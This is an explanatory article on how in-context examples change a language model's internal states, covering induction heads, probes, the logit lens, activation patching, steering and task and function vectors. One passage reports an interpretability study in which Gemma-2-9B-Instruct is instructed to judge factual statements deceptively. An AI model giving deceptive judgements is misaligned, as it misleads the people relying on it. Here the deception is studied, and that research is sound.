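# How In-Context Examples Change a Language Model's Internal Representations and Decisions

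## Prompts, layers and the tools for looking inside

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed, and its prompt is the text it receives before it writes anything. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that comes from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The subject drew wide attention with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 on tasks such as translation and three-digit arithmetic, using prompts that contained a few worked examples followed by a new case. GPT-3 did well on many of these tasks without further training.

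It is harder to determine what the examples change inside the network, and researchers still disagree about it. Following the disagreement requires some knowledge of how a model processes a prompt and of the tools people use to inspect that process.

### One prompt from start to finish

Take the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:". A capable model continues it with "Cairo".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split the same text in different places. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents an inspection tool for non-experts. The model then turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers.

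A stack of layers, often dozens of them, then works on these vectors. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys the field, write the state h of the tokens after layer ℓ roughly as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The residual stream is the running total at one token position. Each layer only adds to it, so the final state is the original token vector plus the layers' contributions, and researchers can ask what each contribution did.

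Attention moves information between tokens. An attention module contains many heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and takes its dot product with the "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head can't use later positions, so the state at "Japan" contains nothing about Egypt, but the state at the final colon can include information from the whole prompt. The MLP works on one position at a time, and researchers often find that it is involved in recalling facts from training.

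After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final colon by an "unembedding" matrix, W_U. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the logit of "Cairo" is 2 higher than that of "Alexandria", "Cairo" is about 7.4 times as likely. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again to choose the next one.

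In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information from worked examples reaches the last token of country-capital prompts in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. They blocked information flow between chosen positions by replacing attention keys and values with those from a prompt of random words, then checked whether the model could still answer. On the simplest route, information flows from each country to its capital, then from all the capitals and the new country to the last token. With only that route open, the model kept less than 60% of its normal accuracy. Adding links from each example to the next brought it back to at least 90% when the prompt had ten examples. These links were mostly in the lower half of the network, while information reached the last token mostly in the middle and upper layers. In the prompt above, the state at "Santiago"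 therefore probably contains some information from "Japan: Tokyo" before the final colon draws on it.

### Demonstrations, instructions and characters

"Japan: Tokyo" is a demonstration, a worked input-output example in the prompt. A demonstration is also called a shot, so the Egypt prompt is a two-shot prompt. An instruction, such as "Name the capital of Egypt," states the task directly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that chat models such as ChatGPT handle instructions alone fairly well and rarely need long lists of examples.

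A system prompt is text that comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave or who to be. Usually the company behind a product writes it and the user never sees it. Developers want some of this text to take priority over what users type. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives each instruction a level of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Neither users nor outside developers can override the rules at the highest level.

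Persona framing asks the model to take on a character, as in "You are a medieval mapmaker." The persona is the character whose voice and traits the model produces. Without such a request, a chat model's persona is its default assistant character. A request for a different persona can come in a system prompt, an ordinary instruction, or demonstrations in the character's voice.

A prompt does not change the model's weights. On each run, the model has only its trained weights and the text it is given, so removing the text removes its effect. Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues training on new data and changes the weights, so its effects persist into every later conversation. Inside the network, a system prompt and a demonstration are both sequences of tokens, and they can affect the answer only through the states that the layers compute from them.

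### Induction heads

The induction head was the first mechanism for in-context learning that researchers worked out in detail. Given a sequence of the form A B ... A, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, argued for its importance in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

If a text contains A followed by B, predicting B when A appears again takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so B's position records that B came after A. At the second A, the other head, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to B's position and raises B's logit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough, because the second A has nothing to match at B's position until the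 first head has copied the information there. The mechanism works for any A and B, including random tokens, which makes induction heads easy to find. The usual test, described in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), is to feed the model the same random sequence twice in a row and measure how much of each head's attention goes to the token that followed the current one the first time.

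Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser version of the mechanism, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, accounts for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning more broadly than most people do, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing the induction heads greatly reduced this improvement in small models without MLPs, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) added some causal evidence, reporting that blocking only the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads of Llama-3-8B lowered few-shot performance about as much as removing those heads completely.

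Literal induction would get the Egypt prompt wrong, though. The last token is a colon, and the earlier colons were followed by "Tokyo" and "Santiago", so a head that only copies would promote those two cities. "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt and has to come from the weights. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a matching difference between copying and recall. Removing a set of middle and upper MLPs had little effect when the answer was in the prompt, but those MLPs were crucial when the model had to recall the answer from training.

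### Five tools for reading and changing internal states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors. For a yes-or-no property it computes

w · h + b

and answers yes if the result is positive. To build one for "this country is in Africa", a researcher would collect the states at many country names, label them, and fit w and b to the labels. High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can recover the property from the state. Even that needs a check, because a flexible enough probe can fit almost anything. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as well, and trusting the result only if it does much worse on those. A failed probe proves little in the other direction. The property may be present in a form that no linear classifier can recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses.

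A larger problem is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. A probe might read "Africa" off the state at "Egypt" with perfect accuracy, and the model could still produce "Cairo" without using that information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how far a probe's findings match what the model uses in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively, and took a probe that reads truth from its states. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a state into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features once by how closely each one aligns with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True-or-False output responds to it. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would have given fewer than one.

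Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and measured how often the model's answers flipped. Removing 16 features from both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equally small set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%. In one run, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True, with no gain in accuracy, so the flips did not make the model honest.

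*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. It reports that some middle-layer states influence the answer even though a probe can barely read the count from them. A probe reads the count well from some final-layer states, but changing those states does not affect the answer.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the state at a middle layer and decodes it as if it were the last:

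logits(ℓ) = W_U h(ℓ)

The result is a ranking of tokens at every depth. Merullo and colleagues applied the method to capital-city prompts in GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers. When the question was about Poland, "Poland" ranked first at layer 18, and "Warsaw" replaced it at layer 19. Researchers also use the method to find the layer where an answer settles, or where a false answer overtakes a true one. Its weakness is that it assumes middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, which may not be true. Later layers may also take something other than the top-ranked token from the state. For example, in the *PatchLens* demonstration, the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. Yet when Lincroft and colleagues moved that state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from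 "Rome" to "Paris".

That move is activation patching: replacing an internal state with one from another run to test what it causes. With M as some measure of the output, such as the logit of "Cairo" minus the logit of "Nairobi", the effect is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replaced state)

For the Egypt prompt, a researcher would run a copy that ends in "Kenya:", save the state at "Kenya" in some layer, and insert it at "Egypt" in the original. If the answer changes to "Nairobi", that state was enough to determine which country the model used. This is causal evidence, which neither a probe nor the logit lens provides.

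*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes pitfalls of patching. The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. The Kenya swap cannot reveal where the model represents that the task is naming capitals, because both prompts share that task. Finding this requires patching between prompts with different tasks, or between one with a task and one without, which is how researchers found task vectors, internal states that make a model do a task without demonstrations. The direction of the patch also matters. If an answer needs both head A and head B, restoring A alone in a broken run does nothing, although breaking A alone in a good run destroys the answer. If either head is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but breaking A alone has no effect, so A looks irrelevant. Real networks have such redundancy, and Heimersheim and Nanda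 cite a case where backup components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to a state, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A common way to compute v is to average the states on prompts that show a trait, such as politeness, and subtract the average on prompts that lack it. A state's projection on v measures how far it already lies in that direction. If adding v makes the output more polite, then moving the state along v can cause politeness, but this doesn't establish that v is the model's own representation of politeness. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a short proof. For small changes, the effect of v on the output scores is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of first derivatives. If a nonzero vector u has Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, so adding v + u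 has approximately the same effect as adding v. If one such u exists, infinitely many directions share this effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors built in two different ways in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in very different directions (cosine −0.54) but gave nearly the same scores. Two vectors that each had little effect would also give similar scores, so this comparison supports the argument less than the algebra does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists some likely and simpler causes of steering failures: the vector can push the state outside the range that later layers were trained on, the direction can be mixed with unrelated features, and the right strength may vary between prompts.

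Many properties occupy several directions at once, which together span a subspace. To find out whether two behaviours share an internal basis, researchers compare their subspaces. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) use the following measure in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, where θ_1 to θ_k are the angles between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces:

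overlap = (cos² θ_1 + ... + cos² θ_k) / k

The overlap between two subspaces runs from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they are identical. The floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular, so their overlap is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. This is the lowest possible score for two planes through the same point in three dimensions, because they always share a line. In 4,096 dimensions, two random planes score about 0.0005 on average. A raw score therefore means little without a baseline of random subspaces. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides such a baseline for its own version of the measure, which averages the unsquared cosines.

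A high overlap between subspaces can still be misleading. Sharma and colleagues compared different kinds of refusal, such as those over copyright and sexual content, and found high overlap almost everywhere, largely because all involve the same general choice between refusing and complying. Once they removed that shared part, the overlaps ranged from low to high, but they still did not reliably predict how much deleting one subspace would disturb another behaviour.

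### Three views of what examples do

Researchers who have applied these tools to in-context learning hold roughly three views. The first is that examples select a task the model already learned in training. The second is that examples lead the model to build a new representation that follows the structure of the prompt. The third is that examples trigger several partial mechanisms at once, and that no single internal state represents the task.

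Examples, instructions and assigned characters all change a model's internal states, and the tools above can often detect the change. It is much less clear whether such a change predicts a change in the model's honesty, values or harmfulness. This question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

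## The view that examples select a task the model already knows

A language model reads many lists of capitals, bilingual word lists and quiz answers during training. On the selection view, it learns the tasks behind them at that stage, and the demonstrations in a prompt only indicate which task to do. This would explain why so few examples are enough. "Japan: Tokyo" and "Chile: Santiago" help narrow down the task, even though they contain no information about the capital of Egypt.

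### The prompt as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the view a mathematical form that later work still builds on. Documents tend to follow a pattern. A short biography, for example, typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts such text well has to infer that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept, and argue that a model infers the concept of a prompt in the same way. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 ranks "Polish" first, because the examples match a kind of text in which a nationality comes next.

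For a list of possible concepts, the prediction is a weighted average:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(concept | prompt) = p(prompt | concept) × p(concept) / p(prompt)

Here p(concept) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in training, and p(prompt | concept) is the probability of the prompt given the concept.

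Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. Capital texts give the capital 90% of the time and the largest city 10% of the time, and largest-city texts do the reverse. Largest-city texts were four times as common in training, so the prior odds of the capital task are 1:4. "Japan: Tokyo" doesn't change the odds, because Tokyo is both the capital and the largest city. "Australia: Canberra" is nine times as probable under the capital task, so it raises the odds to 9:4.

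| Demonstrations in the prompt | Probability of the capital task | Probability of "Brasília" after "Brazil:" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 26% |
| Australia: Canberra | 69% | 65% |
| The same, plus Turkey: Ankara | 95% | 86% |
| The same, plus Canada: Ottawa | 99.5% | 90% |

The last column averages the two tasks' predictions. After one demonstration, for example, it is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65. Each further example of this kind multiplies the odds by nine, so a handful can overcome a strong prior. (Some researchers use the same log-odds arithmetic to model how a conversation shifts a model's persona.)

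Real prompts are odd documents, though. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so even the right concept makes the joins between examples improbable, and this could throw the inference off. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept can still win. Their proof assumes documents that come from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. Call the right concept θ* and a rival θ. The condition is that, for every rival,

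KL_1(θ*‖θ) + ... + KL_k(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. KL_j is the divergence between the two concepts' predictions for the jth token of an example, k is the length of an example, and the ε terms bound the error introduced by the unnatural starts and separators. If the inequality holds, the predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows. Longer examples add terms to the left side of the inequality and none to the right, so the words of the input also provide evidence about which concept applies.

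To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and a 16-layer model reached 85% with 64 examples of ten tokens each. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or had random transitions between tokens. It also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training, as the selection view predicts, because examples can only select a task the model has already learned. The small models shared some of GPT-3's quirks, such as sensitivity to the order of examples. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

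This is good evidence that in-context learning can arise by selection, but weaker evidence that it does in large models. Real text doesn't come from five hidden Markov models, and the theorem describes an ideal predictor that has fitted its training data exactly. Bayes' rule also constrains only the output probabilities, so a network could get them right without any single internal state that represents the task. Some researchers have found states that track the ideal belief in small transformers, where they can calculate that belief exactly. In large models, the search for such states began with a patching experiment.

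### Extracting a task vector

If examples select a task, it should be possible to separate working out the task from doing it. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, wrote this as

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

where T is the model, S the demonstrations, x the query, and θ(S) a vector that depends on the demonstrations alone. They guessed that the lower layers compute θ at the last token and that the remaining layers apply it to the query. An ordinary run can't test this, because the last token's state may already contain information about the query, and the upper layers can still attend to the demonstrations. Their procedure removes both problems:

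1. Write a prompt with demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model and save the state at the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Write a new prompt with only the real query, "Corn →".
4. At layer L, replace the arrow's state with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers run.

If the model answers "Yellow", the vector was enough to specify the task, because the second prompt has no demonstrations and the first never mentioned corn.

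Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, verb forms, letter manipulation and factual recall. They used seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families. The best L was an intermediate layer in every model. With the task vector, the models kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations, while the bare query gave 10–20%. On country-capital, LLaMA 13B scored 17% with the bare query, 84% with the vector and 86% with demonstrations. In some cases the vector did much worse than demonstrations. For English-to-Spanish translation in Pythia 2.8B, the vector gave 26% and demonstrations gave 76%.

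They also inserted a task vector while the prompt contained demonstrations of a different task. With demonstrations of "next letter" and a vector for "to uppercase", the model produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With past-tense demonstrations and a vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So the upper layers relied mostly on the vector even when the examples were in the prompt.

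Decoding the vectors with the logit lens sometimes gave a readable description of the task. In LLaMA 13B, the top tokens for country-capital included "capital" and "cities", and those for French-to-English included "English" and "translate". None of these words appeared in the prompts. In Pythia 12B, the same decoding gave mostly single letters and words like "the".

### Building a function vector from attention heads

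A task vector copies everything at one position, including information unrelated to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) worked at the same time on the narrower question of which attention heads bring the task information to the last token.

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate task t, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average ā_t.
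2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "Japan: Santiago, Chile: Tokyo, Egypt:".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its ā_t, and measure how much the correct answer gains:

effect(head) = p(correct | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct | shuffled prompt)

4. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest scores.
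5. Add up those heads' averages for the task. The sum is the function vector, v_t = Σ ā_t.

The top heads made up only 10 of 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They attended mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, as induction heads would, though not all behaved like induction heads on other repeated text. Todd and colleagues applied a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network's layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country-capital, English-French, past tense and plurals.

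| Model | Bare query | Bare query + vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so 100% would mean that the vector does as well as the demonstrations. The choice of heads mattered, since adding an average of GPT-J's whole state to a query without demonstrations gave 9.5%, against 57.5% for the function vector.

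Function vectors also worked in text that doesn't resemble a list of examples. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the country-capital vector it wrote "you think of Amsterdam". The antonym vector raised how often GPT-J produced an antonym after phrases like "When I think of x, I usually" from 0% to 61%.

Several findings suggest that the vector triggers a procedure in the later layers and doesn't contain the answers. Its effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, where little computation remains. The vector also carried more than a preference for certain words. Decoding the country-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", which are possible answers, but a vector rebuilt to match the top 100 decoded tokens scored only 58% on the task, against 83% for the original. On antonyms, the rebuilt vector scored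 5% and the original 48%.

Some function vectors could be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item of a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first item", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector should make the model give the capital of the last item. In GPT-J, it did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations. For antonyms and French translation, the same arithmetic worked only 7% and 6% of the time.

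### What has followed since 2023

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, replicated task vectors in newer models, Google's Gemma 3 family. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better, which fits the idea that the model accumulates evidence. The two exceptions were counting tasks. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from written instructions, and *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applied the function-vector method to models that process images. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a way to choose heads without the patching search, by ranking them on how far their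 output on task prompts differs from their average output on general text.

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct retest, and its results are less favorable. It compared both kinds of vector with eight demonstrations in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and included tasks whose output depends on the whole input. The table shows accuracies for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0% on all four tasks when given only the query. The last row is the paper's own method.

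| Method | Uppercase | Translation | Reverse a sequence | Remove duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight demonstrations | 100% | 69% | 67% | 77% |
| Task vector | 95% | 49% | 9% | 9% |
| Function vector | 98% | 37% | 21% | 57% |
| Task operator | 100% | 67% | 60% | 66% |

The task operator starts from an exact identity. Let u be a head's output when the prompt has demonstrations, and u′ the output it would have at the same position with the demonstrations masked. Then

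u = w u′ + b

where b is what the head takes from the demonstrations and w is the share of its attention left over for everything else. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over 32 prompts for a task, then applied them in prompts without demonstrations. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect whatever the query is. The operator also rescales what each head takes from the query, and it acts at many positions, including the query's own words and the output as the model writes it.

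The positions mattered a lot for harder tasks. In Qwen3-4B, an operator that acted only on the fixed tokens of the prompt's template did as well as the full operator at uppercasing and translation, but at reversing a sequence it scored 8%, while the full operator scored 39%. A vector from the last token would miss most of what the demonstrations contribute to such a task.

The demonstrations could still be selecting something fixed, since the averages w and b are the same for every query, but it would be an operation spread over many positions. This interpretation makes the selection view harder to test. If any task-specific change to the network's computation counts as a selected task, we can't tell from an operator's success whether the model selected a task or learned one.

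### A task vector as a blended demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture instead that the upper layers receive a task vector that acts as a single demonstration, blended from the ones in the prompt. If so, the vector is more like another piece of data than the name of a task, and the upper layers still have to infer the rule from it.

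Their theory concerns linear transformers, simplified models whose attention has no softmax. These models learn to solve problems of the form y = Wx, where the matrix W changes from prompt to prompt and the model sees only example pairs. Dong and colleagues show that training can settle at solutions in which each arrow token collects a weighted sum of the demonstrations. With the inputs as the columns of X, the outputs as the columns of Y, and weights β, the sum consists of a blended input Xβ and a blended output Yβ. Someone who inserts that state into a bare prompt gives the model one example to learn from, and its estimate of W is then proportional to

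W′ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so W′x is always a multiple of Yβ. Such a matrix can't handle most tasks that require turning x into y and also y into x. If it does both, x and y lie along the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice gives back x, so c² = 1, and y is either x or −x.

They looked for the same limit in a real model, Llama-7B, by mixing tasks with their inverses in prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". With a task vector, the model had converted lowercase to uppercase with 91% accuracy and the reverse with 99%. On the mixed task, accuracy was 100% with ten demonstrations but 55% with the task vector, because the model could find the right letter but not the right case. Accuracy also fell on singular-plural, from 76% with demonstrations to 51% with the vector, and on English-Italian, from 70% to 47%. The exceptions were copying, at 98%,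 and antonyms, at 73%, which correspond to y = x and, more loosely, y = −x.

The pattern fits the prediction well, but it doesn't rule out selection. The proof covers linear transformers, whereas the upper layers of a full model are nonlinear, so one vector could in principle switch on "change the case", just as one vector switches on "give the opposite". The experiment shows that Llama-7B formed no such vector at the last arrow. The selection view can also explain this result. Antonym pairs are common in ordinary text, but lists that swap case in both directions are not, so the model may have had no ready-made task to select.

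It is also unclear how literally to take "a single demonstration". In the linear models, a task vector did about as well as one real example. In Llama-13B, inserting a task vector into a bare prompt gave 85% on grammatical tasks, while one real example gave 56%. On factual recall the two were nearly equal, at 69% and 70%. A blend of ten examples may well be more informative than any one of them, so the higher grammatical score is consistent with the conjecture, but the comparison gives it little support.

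The disagreement is about whether the upper layers use the vector to retrieve a procedure learned in training or fit a rule to it. Patching shows only that the vector is sufficient for the task, which is compatible with both readings. Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences, which seems to favour the first reading, because a phrase like "When I think of x, I usually" contains no demonstrations.

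### Negated sentences

Most tasks in this literature replace one word with another, but *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) studies negation, which depends on sentence structure. In "I do not call customer service often", a model can be asked to find the negation word, "not", or its scope, the part of the sentence that "not" applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto built task vectors and function vectors from ten demonstrations in GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, and tested them on cases that each model got right with demonstrations.

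For the negation word, the vectors restored about 90% of this performance in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3, roughly the same as for antonyms. For scope, they restored between 0% and 50%, depending on the vector and the answer format. Qwen3 could extract the scope with 76% accuracy with demonstrations, so the vectors did not fully capture a task the model could do.

The structure of the task seems to be at least part of the reason the vectors did poorly. Yanaka and Yamamoto also consider that the scope is several words long and a vector may have trouble guiding a long answer. But the vectors also did poorly in a format that asks only for the last word of the scope ("often" in the example), although both models were bad at this format even with demonstrations, at 25% and 33%. Like the result on reversing sequences, this suggests that a single vector works when the task is a simple mapping but tends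 to fail when the answer depends on how the parts of the input fit together.

### Judging a vector by the whole distribution

All of these tests count correct answers, but in the Bayesian account the demonstrations also set a degree of belief in each task. In the earlier example, the ideal prediction for Brazil after "Australia: Canberra" is 65% "Brasília" and 35% "São Paulo". A vector that represented only "capitals" would give 90% and 10%, which has the same top answer but overstates how strongly the demonstration supports the capitals task.

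Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a measure that detects this. For each query x, they take the probabilities with demonstrations, P_demo, and those with the vector, P_vec, and average the divergence between them:

d = average over x of KL(P_demo ‖ P_vec), with KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

For the Brazil query this is 0.65 ln(0.65/0.90) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.10) ≈ 0.23; a perfect match would give 0. The sum covers only the task's permitted labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, so it does not measure changes in the rest of the vocabulary. It can be calculated from the model's own predictions, without correct answers. Across four extraction methods, four datasets and two models, lower d correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6.

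The older vectors do badly on these classification tasks. Over eight datasets, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 63% accuracy with the query alone and 83% with 30 demonstrations. Task vectors raised accuracy to 71%, about 38% of the gain from demonstrations, and function vectors raised it to 67%, about 17% of the gain. When LLaMA-2-13B classified sentences as subjective or objective, demonstrations raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, but neither kind of vector raised it.

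Kwon and colleagues then built a vector designed to make d small. They ran 256 unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations, and fitted a matrix W that predicts how the demonstrations would change the final state from the state without them. For a new query with state h, the vector is Wh, so it differs from query to query. This raised the average for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 75% and gave the lowest d on all eight datasets.

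The criterion d is stricter than accuracy, and a vector meant to stand in for the demonstrations should meet it. But meeting it is little evidence about mechanism. The matrix acts on the last layer, after the model has done its own processing, so it could imitate the effect of the demonstrations without resembling anything the model does with them. When the method was transferred from a 72-billion-weight Qwen model to one with 7 billion weights, the small model's accuracy at classifying sentences as subjective or objective rose to 90%, compared with 76% from its own demonstrations. A vector that only selected one of the small model's existing abilities would be unlikely to beat those demonstrations by so much, so part of the skill probably came from the larger model along with the matrix.

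## The view that examples build new representations

People often give large models prompts that define something new, such as an invented product name, a private code or the rules of a made-up game. These prompts seem to pose a problem for the selection view, on which a prompt can only pick out something the model learned in training. On the construction view, the model computes something its weights do not store, such as the coefficients of a formula or a map of how words relate, and holds it in its internal states. Theorists have worked out how attention could fit a formula to examples, and experimenters have looked for new structure in the states of trained language models.

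### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates how the network's error would change with each weight, then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can do the equivalent of one such step on the examples in a prompt while its own weights stay fixed.

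Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i) and the formula to fit is y = Wx. The average squared error is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W x_i − y_i)²

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W x_i − y_i) x_i

If W starts at zero, the first term in the brackets disappears. The new W is (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, and its prediction for a query x_q is

prediction = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i x_q)

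To get the same result from attention, von Oswald and colleagues made two simplifications. They used linear attention, which omits the softmax, and they put each pair into a single token (x_i, y_i), with the query token as (x_q, 0). They chose weights so that the query and key vectors contain only the x part of a token and the value vector contains only the y part. The dot product of query and key is then x_i x_q, and the layer multiplies it by y_i and adds up the results. If the output matrix scales the sum by η/N, the layer produces exactly the prediction above. In their version the sign is reversed, and a final projection flips it. The same argument works when x and y are vectors.

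Suppose the rule is y = 2x and the examples are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The step size η/N is 0.2, and the query is x = 3.

- Gradient descent gives W = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.
- Attention gives 0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.2 × 30 = 6.

The arithmetic is the same in a different order, and the attention layer never computes W as a separate quantity.

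One step is enough here only because 0.2 is the right step size for these inputs. With 0.1, the first step gives W = 1 and a prediction of 3. A second attention layer can continue from there because the first layer also subtracts W × x from each example's y, which turns the pairs into (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, the same prediction that a second step of gradient descent would give. A stack of K such layers can therefore carry out K steps of gradient descent.

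This shows what attention can do, but training might produce something else. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and its own rule, so memorising rules would not help. The trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions, even on inputs scaled differently from those in training. Blending its weights with the hand-built ones left the error unchanged. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent because they also transformed the inputs between steps, which speeds up the fit. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that a single linear attention layer can do no better than one gradient step.

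Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, reached a similar result at the same time with a more complicated construction, which needs several layers, including MLPs, to carry out one step. They also found that trained transformers match the performance of formulas fitted by gradient descent, but it is unclear whether training produces the weights in their construction.

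If a model works this way, it learns a fitting procedure during training and gets the rule from the prompt, so the value W = 2 need not have appeared in any training problem. Von Oswald and colleagues connect this to "mesa-optimization", a term from AI safety research for when a trained model itself runs an optimization process.

### Whether language models work this way

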